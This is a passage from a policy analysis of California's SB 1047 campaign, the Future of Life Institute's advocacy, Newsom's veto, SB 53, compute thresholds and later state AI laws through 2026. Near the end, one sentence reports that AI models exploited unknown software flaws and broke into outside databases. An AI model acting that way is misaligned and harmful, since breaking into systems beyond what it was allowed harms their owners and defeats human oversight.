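The three co-sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, did the central work. They worked with Wiener on the bill, and they or their affiliates paid for the two polls that FLI cited. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, helped to write the bill and spoke to Musk about it a few days before Musk endorsed it, according to Lovely. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), which the co-sponsors published on the day of the veto,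 lists their allies.

More than 70 academic researchers were on the list. The best-known intervention was a letter on 7 August from Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Lawrence Lessig and Stuart Russell to Newsom and the leaders of both houses of the Legislature. They called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation, and stressed that it did not require a licence or make companies automatically liable for a catastrophe. They particularly supported its whistleblower protections. Bengio (2024) answered Li's criticisms in Fortune on 15 August.

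More than 120 employees of leading AI companies also backed the bill. Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?* mentions an open letter to Newsom from over 100 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, so the staff's support undercut the claim that only outsiders thought the rules workable.

Other allies included unions such as the Service Employees International Union, the screen actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the California Federation of Labor Unions. More than 180 artists, mostly from Hollywood, also supported the bill, as did the National Organization for Women and over 100 youth leaders. Accountable Tech, a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, ran a petition that more than 7,000 people signed. In September, over 4,000 supporters called the governor's office.

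The co-sponsors' release listed prominent allies and people available for interviews but did not name FLI. FLI used its mailing list, spokesmen and advertising money mainly to spread arguments that others had developed. Its call to action may have produced some of the 4,000 calls, but neither FLI nor the co-sponsors said how many. FLI also did not say how many of its subscribers lived in California, where a call to the governor would have carried the most weight.

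In 2024, FLI gave a grant to Encode, one of the bill's co-sponsors. Some of that money may have helped pay for the campaign, but the grant did not make FLI a sponsor of the bill.

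## The veto, FLI's criticism of it and the laws that followed

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, a day before his deadline. In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He also accepted that rules for California alone might be warranted if Congress did nothing. But he objected to how the bill chose which models to regulate and to the evidence behind it.

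### Newsom's reasons and FLI's reply

The bill covered models based on the computing power and cost of their training, which Newsom thought was a poor guide to danger. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous", and that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored where a model was used. Developers would have had the same duties whether a covered model wrote recipes or helped doctors choose treatments. He wanted rules to be based on an "empirical trajectory analysis", a study of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. The federal AI Safety Institute was then preparing guidance that he thought would help.

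These objections call for different remedies. The law should cover more models if small ones are as dangerous as large ones, but fewer uses if large models mostly do harmless work. Regulating by use works for a model that screens job applicants, because the harm comes from how the employer uses it. This approach is poorly suited to the weapons and cyberattacks that SB 1047 addressed, since an attacker could get help from a general chatbot that its developer meant for homework and email.

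FLI did not answer these points. In its statement the next day, Aguirre called the veto "incredibly disappointing" and said it left Californians vulnerable to cyberattacks, autonomous crimes and biological weapons. FLI claimed in the headline of its next newsletter that Newsom had caved to Big Tech, but it gave no evidence that lobbying had caused the veto.

### Whether the bill only enforced existing promises

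Aguirre wrote that SB 1047 "simply" aimed to hold the largest companies to voluntary commitments they had already made. Other supporters made the same argument, which *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) traces to two sets of promises. In July 2023, seven companies told the White House that they would test their models before release (partly with outside experts), protect unreleased weights from theft, and report publicly on what their models could do. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a larger group promised to publish safety frameworks and to hold back models whose risks they could not keep within limits set in advance.

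Much of the bill does match these promises. Its testing and security duties resemble the White House commitments, and its safety protocol and ban on releasing unreasonably risky models resemble the Seoul ones. But three of its main provisions went further than the July 2023 commitments:

- **Audits.** The companies had agreed to let outsiders probe their models for dangerous abilities. The bill would have sent in an auditor every year to check whether the company itself was obeying the law.
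- **Shutdown.** The White House commitments did not require companies to be able to shut their models down.
- **Penalties.** The commitments had none, whereas the bill provided for fines and court orders.

The word "simply" was therefore wrong, and FLI had reason to know that. It had asked the Senate committee for compulsory audits because it did not trust companies to check themselves.

Kohler and Klaus made a better case for calling the bill modest. Under the common law of torts, which lets injured people sue for carelessness, AI developers must already take reasonable care that their products do not harm others. In their view, the bill mostly spelled out what that duty required, and its main change was to let California impose costs and court orders on a company that refused to test an advanced model. People can usually sue under tort law only after someone has been hurt, so the power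 to act before a catastrophe was a substantial change. But because developers already had a duty of care, Aguirre exaggerated when he called AI development "unregulated".

### Why companies and politicians opposed the bill

Aguirre wrote that the only reasonable interpretation of the lobbying against the bill was that the companies wanted to play by their own rules and "be accountable to no one".

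Some opponents had other reasons. Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, Democratic members of Congress from California, both worked on AI policy in the House of Representatives. On 19 August 2024, after Wiener had announced his last major amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) asked the speaker of the Assembly not to pass the bill. They argued that:

- the standards and tests a developer would need in order to comply were "significantly underdeveloped";
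- the government could prevent AI-assisted weapons more effectively by controlling the physical materials and tools needed to make them;
- the bill would push developers to keep their models closed, which would hurt small companies and outside research;
- it dealt with speculative misuse while scams and non-consensual pornography were already doing harm;
- Congress should set the rules, because AI was a national and international matter.

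The point about immature science was the strongest. In 2024 there was no agreed test for whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and a developer could have followed its protocol and still not known whether a court would find it careful enough. The bill partly dealt with this by having courts compare a developer's protocol with those of similar companies, so that the standard could improve as practice did. Lofgren and Eshoo's argument that an open model restricted in California could be released from another state was weaker, because the bill covered any developer that did business in California.

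Both politicians supported the bill's whistleblower protections and welcomed its public reporting requirements. They had also defended California's privacy and clean-air laws when others in Congress wanted federal law to override them. Aguirre was writing about companies, and the politicians' letter is not evidence of what Google's or Meta's lobbyists wanted. But it shows that a person could oppose SB 1047 and still want AI companies to answer to the public, so Aguirre's interpretation was not the only reasonable one.

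Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Musk "cautiously supported it", according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*. Musk owned xAI, which was also training large models, so two developers that could expect the bill to cover them were prepared to accept it. Their support counts against Aguirre's description of the industry, but it also makes it harder for the other companies to argue that nobody could have complied.

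OpenAI's response to the veto slightly supports his suspicion. The company said it looked forward to working with lawmakers on deepfakes, child safety and AI literacy, none of which was the subject of SB 1047. Google said it wanted to work on safeguards with the governor and the federal government. Supporters and critics of the veto both claimed to be resisting the big companies. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, thanked Newsom for helping small entrepreneurs and academics dominate instead of "big tech", while Accountable Tech called the veto a giveaway to the same companies.

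### Training compute as a measure of danger

A few weeks before the veto, Aguirre defended the bill's compute thresholds, the part Newsom would criticise most. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, an Associated Press story, quotes him as saying that compute was "by general consensus" about the best available measure of which models might be dangerous. He conceded that the thresholds did not capture exactly what regulators wanted, but thought this was a poor reason to do nothing.

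There was no such consensus. In the same story Sara Hooker, who led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, said there was "no clear scientific support" for using compute as a proxy for risk. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, said compute was already becoming obsolete as a measure because developers were getting more out of smaller models.

Still, critics had no better way to decide in advance which models to examine. A company can calculate compute before training, but it has to build a model before it can test for dangerous abilities. SB 1047 used compute and cost only to decide which developers had to run tests. Whether they could release a model depended on the risk it posed. The bill therefore combined measuring compute with evaluating "actual risks", which Newsom presented as alternatives.

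The method misses dangerous models that fall below the threshold, and by 2026 this had become a serious problem. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations. backslashN (2026) added in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the figure includes the later stages of training. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" still allows Anthropic's strongest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, to have used more.

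SB 1047 would therefore not have covered most of the Claude models released in 2026, even if Newsom had signed it. He was right that a compute threshold would miss important models, but he had expected the danger to come from small, specialised ones. The models below the threshold included general-purpose frontier systems, because developers had learned to train them more efficiently.

From 2027 a state agency could have lowered the compute figure each year, but the fixed $100 million cost floor would have limited which models it could cover. At a price of one dollar per 10^18 operations, the two thresholds match, because 10^26 operations cost $100 million. At 50 cents, a model would need 2 × 10^26 operations to reach the floor, so lowering the compute figure would bring in no new models. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could have been covered only if the price were above two dollars.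 Computing power usually gets cheaper, so the annual changes would probably have done little about efficient models. Aguirre's view that compute was the best threshold "for now" was defensible in September 2024, but the bill he supported had no good way to replace it later.

AI companies have since proposed other measures. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies set themselves limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training (lower is better). An efficient developer can reach a low loss with relatively little compute, so a limit on loss could catch models that a compute threshold misses. But pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Responding to Pachocki, Kaplan favoured shared measures but saw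 drawbacks in basing a limit on loss.

### What California enacted instead

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom announced that he would work with a group of experts on new rules. The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford researcher who had criticised SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. In their final report, in June 2025, they recommended more transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation, under the motto "trust, but verify". Kohler and Klaus had used almost the same phrase in October 2024 to describe the approach of SB 1047.

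Wiener turned some of the group's recommendations into SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes it as "much narrower" than SB 1047.

| Subject | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with revenue over $500 million |
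| Safety plan | Required, with a duty of reasonable care | Required, but the developer chooses its own standards |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
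| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million |
| Whistleblowers protected | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees responsible for critical safety risks |

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030. The Legislature removed them in September 2025 to address opponents' concerns, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wanted developers to at least disclose whether they could shut a model down, but the committee's September summary of the bill does not include that requirement.

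SB 53 also narrowed the definition of an incident. SB 1047 would have required a developer to report the theft of a model's weights if the theft demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. SB 53 requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury, so the thieves could have the weights for months before the developer had to tell the state.

Newsom had faulted SB 1047 for judging models by their size, yet SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and makes it harder to update. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* sets out the definitions that the department must review. From 2027 the department makes recommendations every year, but only the Legislature can change the threshold. Like SB 1047, SB 53 doesn't cover efficient models that fall below the threshold, and it only encourages developers to report incidents that involve them.

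Winshell (2025) writes in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that industry lobbying helped shape the final text of SB 53. Senator Scott Wiener said in a press release, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, that SB 53 put voluntary commitments into law and created no new liability for harm. That description fits SB 53 much better than it fitted SB 1047. After the cuts, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress were still listed as opponents, and the California Chamber of Commerce wanted further amendments, though the committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. If those positions were current, they support Aguirre's charge better than anything FLI offered in 2024, at least against those trade groups, but Anthropic supported the bill.

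FLI welcomed SB 53. Michael Kleinman, FLI's head of US policy, applauded Newsom in *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation* (2025) and called the signing "a landmark moment", but added that more work remained. He did not mention the missing audits. He also said lawmakers had begun to give AI "the same safeguards" that exist for medicines and aircraft. That was a large exaggeration, since regulators must approve a new drug or airliner before a company can sell it, while SB 53 requires no approval and sets no safety standard.

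### New York, Illinois and Newsom's new proposals

Other states followed California. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) finds that the California, New York and Illinois laws take the same basic approach: transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, the same period as in SB 1047, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

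Illinois adopted the audit requirement that California had dropped. Its law, signed in July 2026, will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls it the first state law to require such audits. SB 1047's audits would have started two years earlier.

FLI still considered promises from companies inadequate in June 2026, when its president welcomed a White House executive order on AI but said that "voluntary frameworks are not enough". FLI was also still spending on state campaigns. The advertising drive it launched that February began in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, according to *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026).

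*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) called SB 53 a critical first step but said California needed better ways to evaluate models and more information about serious incidents. Over the previous year, models had exploited unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases.

On 18 November 2026 Newsom backed recommendations for a much stricter system. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists state safety standards for all AI companies, independent testing during and after training, and verified plans for shutting models down. Under these proposals, the state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Hashim, Irwin and Ford called the proposals "sweeping" in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026).

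Several of these proposals resemble parts of SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed, but the emergency shutdown power goes further. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, but the Attorney General would have had to ask a court for an order. Newsom had recently signed two laws on outside checks. One set up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and the other created a state registry of AI auditors. In April 2024 FLI had asked for audits by state-certified firms. The November recommendations would make independent checks compulsory, but they are not yet law.
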